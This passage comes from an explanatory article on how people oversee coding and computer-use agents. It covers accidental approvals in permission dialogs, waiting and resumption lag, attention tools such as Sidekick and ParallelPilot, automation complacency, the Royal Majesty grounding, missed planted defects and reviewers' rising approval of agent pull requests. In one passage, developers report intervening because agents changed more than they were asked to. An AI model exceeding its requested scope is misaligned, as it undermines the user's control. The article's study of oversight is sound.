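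### What the remedies cost

Users disliked the delay and misunderstood its purpose. Many thought Mozilla had added it to make them read the dialog, and some set it to zero. When Ruderman expressed frustration at this, one of these users replied that ordinary users don't read bug reports and that a line of text could have explained the countdown. The developer who preferred a one-second delay wanted no visible sign of it, because most people would not be ready to click before it ended. But anyone who clicked sooner would get no response and might click again.

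Agents ask for approval far more often than browsers ask to install extensions, so even a short delay can become irritating. In *fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens*, Klukas tried to adapt the delay to the user's typing by making Crush's permission dialog ignore keys until none had arrived for 200 milliseconds, or until the dialog had been open for 1.5 seconds. (Charm's release note gives a single figure of 350 milliseconds.) Klukas tested it with keys arriving every 40 milliseconds, or 300 words a minute. Someone typing 40 words a minute leaves about 300 milliseconds between keys, so the dialog can start accepting input between two letters of a word. If the next letter is "a", it approves the action, and if it is "s", it approves the action for the rest of the session. Requiring a half-second pause would block more keys from ordinary typing, but it would also delay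 people who are ready to answer.

No delay of this kind makes anyone read the prompt, so it does nothing about people who approve unread out of habit.

Leaving the focus where it is would protect someone in mid-sentence without any delay. But a user may not notice the prompt, which leaves the agent waiting, and people who work by keyboard must first move the focus to it. In *permission popup need to have focus immediately to use without keyboard*, a user of the password manager 1Password, who mentions health issues, complains of having to reach for the mouse each time. One Cursor user suggested that the prompt take over the input box only when the person isn't typing, and otherwise wait until she has sent her message. That looks like a good compromise for coding agents, although the agent would have to wait while she finished.

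Another option is to approve with a key that people don't use for anything else in the same window. Cmd+Enter is unsuitable in Cursor because it also sends messages. Requiring a mouse click is safer, but it shuts out people who cannot use a mouse. Many users also want to approve with Enter. When Enter did not work in a newer Cursor window, Morag Brin reported it as a bug (*Enter key does not approve shell commands in Agents Window (Glass UI)*), and staff promised a fix in version 3.8.

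Designers can also make refusal the default, so that a stray Enter denies the request. In a later test for Firefox's file-upload prompt, Zuehlcke checks that "Cancel" is the default button and works immediately, while "Upload" is inactive at first. An accidental refusal is annoying, as the Cursor user who cancelled a wanted command found, but it is usually easier to fix than a deletion. Anthropic went further in November 2026 with an optional setting that makes Claude Code deny any action that would otherwise wait for approval, and then continue. No prompt appears for a stray keypress to approve, but the agent has to finish the task without those actions.

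## Waiting minutes for an agent and returning to its work

When an agent works for several minutes, its user has to decide whether to stay and watch. Watching may let her catch a mistake early, but most of the time nothing will need her attention. She can get something else done if she leaves, but part of her attention will stay on the agent because it may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment.

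Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 daily users of agents about their most recent micro-waits. Ten often watched the agent in case it made an error or a wrong assumption. This sometimes helped, as when one of them saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But they mostly found the agent's *trace*, the running record of its reasoning and actions, too hard to follow, and felt they were wasting time by watching it. One person who could not judge what the agent was doing said, "I basically trust it".

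Eleven of the 12 people switched to other work during waits, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They often spent longer on these other activities than they intended. One person had missed an agent finishing despite watching for it, and said this happened "all the time". These findings rely on people's memories of their own waits, so they are better evidence of how the waits feel than of how much the work suffers.

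The choice would be easier if people knew how long they had. A programmer whose code always takes eight minutes to compile can go and make tea, but one interviewee said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Pu and colleagues tried to predict how long waits would last with a language model. Its estimates were too inaccurate to use and tended to be too long, so a countdown based on them would often have brought people back late.

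Most research on interruptions concerns people who stop one task, do another and then return to the first. Pu and colleagues argue that a micro-wait differs because the user has to keep track of both tasks at once. In a later experiment, six of their 16 participants said they broke off from a side task to check whether the agent had stalled or needed them. If this account is right, people should do worse on the side task too, but the experiment did not measure their performance on it.

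### What people lose while they are away

*Resumption lag* is the time between a person's return to a task and her next action in it. Altmann and Trafton explained it in 2002 with a model called *memory for goals*. In the model, each goal has a level of activation in memory that depends on how often and how recently the person has thought about it. She acts on the most active goal. When she attends to another task, the old goal's activation falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. She can slow the fall by rehearsing the goal, and something on the screen may remind her of it when she returns.

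Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested the model on students who were programming a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds, the computer interrupted them with the task of tracking a moving aeroplane with the mouse. They took 1.55 seconds to make their next click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when undisturbed. In a second experiment, the interruptions lasted between 3 and 58 seconds. The researchers' fitted curve shows the lag before the next click growing from about 1.2 seconds to 1.8 as interruptions get longer, with half of that growth reached when they last 13 seconds.

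The students in the second experiment also made errors, meaning clicks that departed from their own usual order. About 2% of their first clicks were wrong after a 3-second interruption and 10% after one of 38 or 58 seconds. The activity during the interruption seems to have mattered too. In a third experiment, 5% to 7% of first clicks were wrong after a demanding memory task, but only 1% to 3% after following the aeroplane or doing nothing. By the same logic, a user who answers a difficult email during a wait should find it harder to resume the task than one who looks out of the window.

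Very short interruptions can cause errors too. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat seven steps whose initials spelled UNRAVEL. Each step was a simple judgement about a letter and a digit, such as whether one was red or yellow, and nothing on the screen showed which step came next. Now and then the students had to stop and type a few characters before carrying on. Just after interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, they chose the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for steps later in the run. For interruptions of 2.8 seconds, the figures were 4.3% and 2.0%.

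The interruptions made students lose their place, but when they chose the right step, they were as likely as before to get its answer right. They had recovered by the second step after an interruption. A developer who returns to an agent's changes may therefore review each file as well as ever but forget which ones she has already checked.

Altmann and colleagues note that earlier studies usually found the opposite, with people working more slowly after interruptions but making no more errors. Many of those studies used richer displays, and people may have used the extra time to work out from the screen where they were. So a tool that keeps the user's request and her progress in view might replace some errors with a delay of a second or two. But the user also has to learn what the agent did, because it goes on changing things while she is away, unlike the video recorder, which stayed as the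 students had left it.

It is unclear how these effects grow over a wait of several minutes. Monk and colleagues tested nothing longer than a minute. They describe an older experiment by Gillie and Broadbent in which a 2.75-minute interruption did no measurable harm to people playing a computer game, but they think its measures were too coarse to detect a lag. Newer studies disagree about whether the length of an interruption matters. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning and Performing* reports that people needed 4.2 seconds to resume after long interruptions and 2.1 seconds after short ones. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, length made no difference, but people lost 485 to 639 milliseconds depending on when the interruption came.

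The estimates for software work are far larger. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Much of the gap is probably because the students only had to make the next click to count as recovered, while a developer has to rebuild her understanding of a program. The same paper cites a study of 17 developers in which interruptions they had chosen themselves could be more disruptive than those from outside. A developer who reads email while an agent works is choosing to interrupt herself.

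*Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* reviews evidence that people with less working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds, slow down more and make more errors after an interruption. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* lists forgetting to resume among the well-known effects of interruptions. If a user forgets to return to an agent that has asked a question, the work doesn't continue until they remember.

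### Giving people a reason to stay

Some of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed had tried to plan their next step while they waited. But they had to open another tab to write their ideas down, and a new chat there had no access to the work in progress. Pu and colleagues therefore built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's chat in the same tab. As the agent works, a separate model reads its work and lists decisions that the user's prompt left open. If the user asked for a tool to organise a shared meal, for example, Sidecar might list the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. It also suggests directions to explore. The user can ask questions or draft the next prompt in Sidecar, and nothing reaches the main agent until the user sends it.

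In the experiment, eight people made short videos and eight built small web tools, working for about 15 minutes with Sidecar and 15 minutes without. They could do whatever they normally did while waiting. A typical wait lasted about 75 seconds. They spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 with it.

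Those figures come from logs, which are better evidence than memory but did not capture everything. One participant picked up a phone so that the agent could stay on the screen, which would have been logged as staying. But participants' own ratings showed the same pattern. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for how much attention drifted from the task fell from 6 to 3, and the median for progress made during the wait rose from 2 to 5.

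Mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking because it was about their own task. The rest went into interpreting suggestions and relating them to what the agent was doing, which was hardest when the suggestions concerned work several steps ahead. One person felt caught in a loop because following up one idea brought up another. The added effort is a drawback for someone who would otherwise have rested for a minute, and some interviewees had said that not every wait needs filling.

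The experiment did not measure whether Sidecar helped anyone find errors. Participants did not report a significantly better understanding of what the agent was doing, or notice significantly more choices they had not asked for. However, six described discovering an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, which could spare them from waiting for something they would have rejected. Many said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, so they would depend on Sidecar's model to pick out the decisions that mattered.

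The control condition was an ordinary chat with no side panel, so the comparison can't show which feature kept people in the tab. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. A trial over several weeks could show whether people still read the suggestions once they are used to them.

### Signals for people who are doing something else

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for users who do something else while the agent works, whereas Sidecar is for those willing to stay. It works with *computer-use agents*, which operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing. A small window stays on top of the user's other work and shows a one-sentence summary, a picture of the agent's screen and a colour.

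The window's colour depends on a second model, which compares the screen before and after each of the agent's actions and judges whether the action had its intended effect. The window is green while things go well. It turns yellow after more than three failed actions in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. When it turns red, Sidekick pauses the agent. When the user comes back, she hears a spoken summary and sees a replay of what the agent did, with colours marking its most recent actions. The agent does not continue until the replay ends.

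Chang and colleagues tested this on 30 people who did two-digit sums while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers instructed the agent to put two wrong scores into each column of 16. In eight-minute sessions, people used an ordinary chat, a chat with a small window of text summaries, or Sidekick. In other sessions they did both tasks by hand.

| Average per session | Ordinary chat | Chat and text window | Sidekick |
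|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.87 | 68.90 | 98.39 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.34 | 11.70 | 12.48 |
| Seconds spent on the agent's work per switch | 12.78 | 10.45 | 8.63 |

Sidekick roughly halved these errors. The differences in switching and viewing time were not statistically significant, so people did not achieve this by watching more. Their arithmetic did not suffer, and they rated the workload about the same with all three interfaces. Across both tasks, people scored 162 points with Sidekick, 148 with the ordinary chat, and 115 by hand. Sidekick's lead over the ordinary chat narrowly missed statistical significance.

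The window of text summaries was no better than the chat alone. One participant found it impossible to read the text while calculating. Another said that the window's unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". A progress display that looks the same whether or not the work is going well can therefore do harm, because people may take the lack of change as a reason not to check.

Most participants credited Sidekick's colours for their success, but the colours may not fully explain it. The planted errors came in pairs, and the window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so two wrong scores might never have triggered a warning. The replay and the marks on recently edited cells could also have shown people where to look, and 13 participants said the marks helped them follow what the agent had just done. Chang and colleagues tested the whole system at once,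 so their results don't show how much each part helped.

The scoring also pushed people to check. A correct spreadsheet entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12. The researchers chose this penalty because people in pilot tests had overlooked errors when it was smaller. Someone using an agent to fill in a spreadsheet in everyday work faces no such penalty and may look less often, whatever the colour of the window.

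Several participants still found Sidekick distracting, and one wanted only a colour that appeared on request. Better timing may help. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a study of 65 people in which 90% preferred a coding assistant that took account of what they were doing, compared with 47% for one that was always present. These figures only measure what people like, though, and an unobtrusive display can also be useless, like the window of text summaries that Sidekick outperformed.

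### Running several agents at once

Many developers fill the wait for one agent by starting another. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who do this regularly, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. The developers described watching for a spinner to stop, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer all along. They most often missed questions and errors, the signals that needed the quickest response. One developer, after concentrating on a single window, "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" in another.

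The attention each agent needs limits how many one person can run at once. Suppose each agent works alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention. One person could keep at most five agents busy. If she also needs half a minute each time to remember what the agent was doing, the limit falls to between three and four. In practice it would be lower, because two agents may need her at the same time.

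Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to reduce this work. Before the agents start, it identifies which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes an order. While they run, a dashboard shows a card for each task, and the card turns yellow and blinks when an agent needs attention. ParallelPilot also keeps summaries of each session for the developer to read when she returns to it.

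Sixteen developers each had 20 minutes to make up to six changes to a small app with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes to do the same with another app without it. They finished an average of 5.69 changes with the tool and 4.19 without, and completed 63% more changes per minute with it. The number of agents they ran at once peaked at an average of 3.25 with the tool, compared with 2.31 without. On a seven-point scale, they rated the effort of keeping track of the agents at 2.75 with the tool and 4.63 without. They rated how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed their attention at 6.19 with the tool and 3.63 without.

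The researchers measured the gains in speed but relied on developers' own reports for the gains in noticing. They checked that each finished change was present in the code, but the developers did not have to review or merge anything, so the faster work could have contained more defects, fewer or the same number. Planning may account for much of the improvement. Of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it, for instance by asking which tasks shared a file.

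Developers did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. This fits the reasons they give for intervening. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. An agent can appear to be working normally on a dashboard in any of these situations, so the developer has to look at the work itself to find the problem, and must also decide when to look.

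The dashboard may even have made that harder. Two developers said that switching between sessions in their usual way made them go over what each agent was doing, which helped them remember it. In Altmann and Trafton's model, this kind of rehearsal slows forgetting. ParallelPilot already provided summaries, so some developers rehearsed less, and one reported "not thinking as hard". Long and colleagues suggest making it easy to get from each summary back to the code and decisions behind it. That would help someone who already suspects a problem more than someone who sees a reassuring card.

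A user can also fill a wait by giving the same agent an unrelated request, but this makes the agent less reliable. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), the completion rates of seven coding agents fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points when the session also contained other unfinished work, and their costs rose. For one of the agents, a module that selected the history relevant to the current task raised completion by 5.5 to 15.5 points when the tasks shared a codebase. Without such a module, the simplest remedy is a separate session for each task, though the user still has to switch between tasks.

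## How a run of good results reduces checking

If an agent's last twenty pieces of work were fine, a glance at the next one can seem like enough to the user. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Checking less after a run of good results can be sensible, since people learn how far to rely on a colleague in much the same way. But a good record is weaker evidence about any single result than about the tool in general, especially if the new task differs from the earlier ones.

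### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that reliable automation can make people miss its failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected.

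Some people used an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than the second.

A likely reason is that each poor spell in the changing routine reminded people that it needed watching, even if the previous ten minutes had gone well. With a constant routine, people had nothing new to learn, so they could settle into a fixed idea of how much attention it needed. This would also explain why the difference took 20 minutes to appear. The constant condition included both low and high reliability, so a run of unsurprising results may reduce checking even when the results are not especially good.

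In another 1993 experiment, May and colleagues found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. But even with poor automation, they did worse than people who did the whole job by hand.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, regardless of how reliable the routine was. The failures were therefore not too hard to see, but people missed them when they also had to track a target and manage fuel.

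Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, found much the same when the automation failed only once. People who did all three flight tasks were worse at noticing this failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. People who only monitored the engine noticed the failure equally well in the first and last ten minutes of a half-hour session. Those with three tasks noticed it less often towards the end, although a decline in vigilance over time could explain some of that.

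Real automation usually fails far less often than the automation in experiments, which has to fail repeatedly within half an hour so that researchers can measure something. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, therefore tested more realistic levels of reliability. People flew by hand while watching a display for failures, and in the second of two studies the automation failed only once in three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired people's monitoring, and they got worse at monitoring a highly reliable system as they gained experience with it. People who trusted the system more also monitored it less effectively. Someone who uses a good AI tool every day is in a similar position, because they have long experience with the tool and have seen few failures.

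### Where the attention goes

These results suggest that people check less because of how they divide their attention among several tasks. A person who neglects the target she is tracking sees it drift at once, but when she neglects the automated task, usually nothing happens. She has gained some time and seen no harm, so she can easily give the automation a little less attention next time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes complacency and automation bias to the person, the situation and the automation together, which is why the same person may check one tool carefully and hardly look at another.

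A person who checks less finds fewer errors, which can lead her to check even less. Suppose a tool gets one result in ten wrong and its user checks one result in five. On average she finds one error in every 50 results. If she assumes the unchecked results were right, she will estimate the tool's error rate at 2% when it is 10%, and further reducing her checks will seem reasonable.

Adding more people does not reliably help. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Several people who rely on the same display can all make the same error.

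### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

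About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot did not check the signal that marked the data as invalid, so it kept steering by the estimates, and for more than 34 hours nobody noticed that the wind and sea were pushing the ship west-southwest.

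The officers still plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the captain required. But they took the position from the GPS, so the chart agreed with the GPS even when the GPS was wrong. The ship also had Loran-C, a separate system that used radio signals from land, and it showed the correct position at the place where the ship ran aground. Two of the officers testified that they sometimes compared the two systems. The third regarded Loran-C as a backup, so he did not compare them. The NTSB concluded that the crew were not deliberately cross-checking.

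As the ship approached land, the officers had other chances to find the error. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from seeing it directly, but the GPS showed the ship on course, so he assumed it was the right buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer took over at 20:00. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. The second officer never found the next buoy, but he told the master that he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A few minutes after the master's last visit to the bridge, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged all the lookouts' reports but did not act on them.

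The hourly plots are consistent with complacency, since they left the GPS effectively unchecked. The second officer's behaviour fits automation bias better, because he followed the display despite having evidence against it.

The NTSB cited the 1993 experiment and thought the officers may have stopped using two independent sources because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. The second officer, however, had not seen most of that record. The cruise line had hired him on 1 May, and he had stood watch alone only since 21 May. He had learned the equipment from its manuals and the other officers, so he may have picked up their way of checking without the experience that led to it. A new employee could similarly learn not to read an AI tool's output closely by seeing that nobody else in the office does.

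The GPS had also failed before, but those failures usually made the radar map jump about and set off an alarm. The officers may have learned from them that a GPS failure would be obvious. But the alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS was using dead reckoning too, with the same speed and heading, the two positions were almost identical and the alarm did not sound.

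A single accident can't show how much the GPS's good record contributed. The NTSB also blamed poor training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act. The installer had not connected a louder alarm for the GPS. Someone had left the depth alarm set to zero. At the usual 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

### When checking less is the right choice

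The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Attention is limited, so someone monitoring several things should look least often at the one that rarely goes wrong, and will miss some failures that happen between looks. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and then show that they looked less often.

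A simple calculation shows the force of this. Suppose that checking a tool takes one minute, and that each minute a fault goes unnoticed adds two minutes of repair work. If a user checks every *T* minutes, checking costs her 1/*T* minutes for each minute that passes. A fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, so it costs *T* minutes to repair. If a fault occurs every *M* minutes on average, the total cost per minute is about

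1/*T* + *T*/*M*

This is lowest when *T* is the square root of *M*. If a fault occurs every 100 minutes, she should check every 10. If the tool becomes a hundred times more reliable, she should check every 100 minutes. Suppose an experimenter counts a fault as missed unless the user finds it within 10 minutes. With the better tool, she will miss about 90% of the faults even though she is checking as often as she should.

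The same calculation limits the objection. A hundredfold gain in reliability justifies checking a tenth as often, but not stopping altogether. Higher stakes justify checking more often, so if each minute that an error went unnoticed did a hundred times as much harm, she should go back to checking every 10 minutes. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* have little defence, because they were already plotting a position every hour and looking at the Loran-C as well would have added very little work.

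Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modeled how people should divide their attention between tasks in a flight simulation. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best way was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability was no reason to look less often in this simulation. When they applied the model to data from earlier research, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty.

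That supports the claim that the participants monitored badly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson thought this was inconsistent with complacency, which should grow as good results accumulate. The participants may still have been learning how to fit the tasks together. Inefficient monitoring also doesn't necessarily mean too few checks, because checking at the wrong moments wastes attention.

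Users seldom know how often an AI tool goes wrong on work like theirs, so it is hard to judge whether they are checking it correctly. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves.

### Defects that pass the tests

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment with planted errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python used a coding agent to write six small functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one task, had a hidden defect in another and visibly failed the tests in the third. After that failure, a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers told all participants that the tests covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

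Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). (One further task had no usable result.) In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

This was not simply because they had accepted the code without checking. In one task, the agent wrote a function that added up members' charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not reveal the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent defect.

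| What participants did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes two defects that people fixed without a targeted check. The biggest drop is between making any check and making a relevant one. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognise it. Counting checks, as the older research on monitoring tends to do, would miss much of what went wrong here, because a user can check often without ever testing the thing that is broken.

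More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. The defects varied widely in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the ignored refunds, while only one of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

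Moray and Inagaki's objection has some merit here too. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort. That is a fair reason to check less, but someone who knowingly skips a check should also be less confident in the result, and the agent's first version had been wrong in four of the six tasks.

### Attention after a visible failure

One interviewee recalled an AI tool citing an article that did not exist, and said the discovery "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some indication of how long this effect might last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = .046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

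If a single good result can undo the effect of a failure, people will rarely stay alert for long with a tool that is usually right. But the evidence is thin, since the 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 from six. Dissanayake and colleagues also report an overall rate of 40% after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35 defects, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles.

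Results from tasks before a failure raise another doubt. People who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If a failure raised attention only temporarily, the rate should later have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Most of the contrast therefore comes from 11 tasks on which people did unusually badly. The rise straight after a failure, from 39% to 50%, is modest. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

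Seeing their own missed errors may have helped people more. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant, who had failed a task that seemed to have gone well, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". People may learn less from a failed test because it also gives them reason to think the tests catch errors, much as the GPS's earlier failures gave people reason to expect an alarm. However, every participant got this feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice. The feedback also did not make participants' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

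### Reviewers who approve more over time

Six short tasks can't show what happens over months of use. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a longer-term trend on GitHub, a site where developers share code. When an agent proposes a change to a project (a *pull request*), a person can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. Yu and colleagues analysed 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

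The researchers ordered the reviews by the reviewer's experience at the time and divided them into tenths. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. When the researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period, approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

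Yu and colleagues suspect that habituation led reviewers to inspect agents' code less closely. They tested several other explanations, with mixed success.

Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% to 41.7%, while approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This is good evidence that the change was specific to agents and not a general rise in leniency, although the figures compare whole groups of reviews and do not follow individual reviewers.

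Another possibility is that later pull requests were easier to review. Their median size did not fall, but size is a crude measure of difficulty, since a one-line change can be harder to judge than a hundred lines of routine code.

A heavier workload could also have made reviewers less careful. The median time between an agent opening a pull request and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that was probably waiting time, and reviewers with a backlog may approve pull requests to clear it. However, the length of the delay had little relation to whether the reviewer approved the pull request.

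The hardest explanation to rule out is that the code got better. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and reviewers should approve more if there is less wrong. Yu and colleagues argue against this in three ways:

- **Experience predicted approval better than the date did.** Better agents should have raised approval for everyone as the year went on. But each reviewer's experience and the date rise together, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so it is difficult to separate the two.
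- **Approval rose by similar amounts for different agents.** Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, it rose by about 9 or 10 percentage points for Copilot, Codex and Devin. In the larger analysis of each agent, though, only Copilot's rise was clearly above zero.
- **Comments fell as approval rose.** Yu and colleagues think that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely. But a reviewer who reads every line of a good change also has less to comment on, so fewer comments could mean less effort or fewer faults.

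Developers learn which tasks an agent handles well and how to describe them, so a team that has worked with an agent for months may get better pull requests from the same model. Approval would then rise and reviewers would comment less, and both changes would track the team's experience with the agent more closely than the calendar date.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. Their results show that many reviewers came to treat agents' code more favourably, but not that they became too trusting. Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests. To find out whether reviewers had become complacent, researchers would need to count the defects in the changes they approved early and late, or run an experiment that planted the same defects in both periods.

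## Why rare errors are missed during long monitoring

People can also miss errors while trying hard to find them. The Royal Air Force noticed this with operators who watched radar screens for hours, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study it. In his laboratory test, published in 1948, a pointer moved around a clock face in equal steps, and people had to report when it made a double step. Their detection rate fell by about ten percentage points after the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

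Other laboratories found similar results. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three of them, all with about 30 signals an hour. People detected between 67% and 85% of the signals at first, and between just over 50% and 75% by the end. In Mackworth's experiments, urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline.

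### Sensitivity and criterion

A person may detect fewer targets because she has become worse at telling them from non-targets, or because she has become more reluctant to report them. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes. *Sensitivity* is how well she can tell targets from non-targets. It is usually measured by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions that targets and non-targets make on her. Her *criterion* is how strong an impression has to be before she reports a target.

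A proofreader with poor eyesight has low sensitivity, while one who marks a word only when she is certain it is wrong has a strict criterion. Both miss spelling mistakes, but the second rarely raises a false alarm by marking a correct word. If someone's detections and false alarms fall together, she has probably become stricter rather than less sensitive.

### Why detection falls during a watch

One explanation for why people detect fewer signals over time is that monitoring is hard mental work and uses up a limited supply of attention. If so, their ability to tell signals from noise should fall, especially in demanding tasks. Another explanation is that people come to expect few signals and so require stronger evidence before reporting one. Their minds may also wander, and they then report nothing until their attention returns.

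Early experiments gave conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory found in 1963 and 1965 that people became stricter about reporting a signal but no less sensitive to it. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, also in 1963, found a clear loss of sensitivity when people watched a steadily moving clock hand to spot brief pauses. Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In his experiment, sensitivity fell when people listened for a slightly louder tone among 30 tones a minute. It did not fall at 15 tones a minute, or when the target was a tone inside a burst of noise. People seem to have become stricter about reporting a signal in every condition.

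Parasuraman's result fits the idea that attention gets depleted, since the task on which people got worse was the most demanding one. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found an even more widespread loss of sensitivity.

*The vigilance decrement* questions some of this evidence. People in many of the studies raised very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate, and mind-wandering can look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a person detects 80% of targets while looking and raises a false alarm on 5% of other events. If she stops looking for a quarter of the watch, these rates fall to 60% and 3.75%. The standard formula then gives a sensitivity of 2.0, down from 2.5, even though she sees as well as before whenever she looks.

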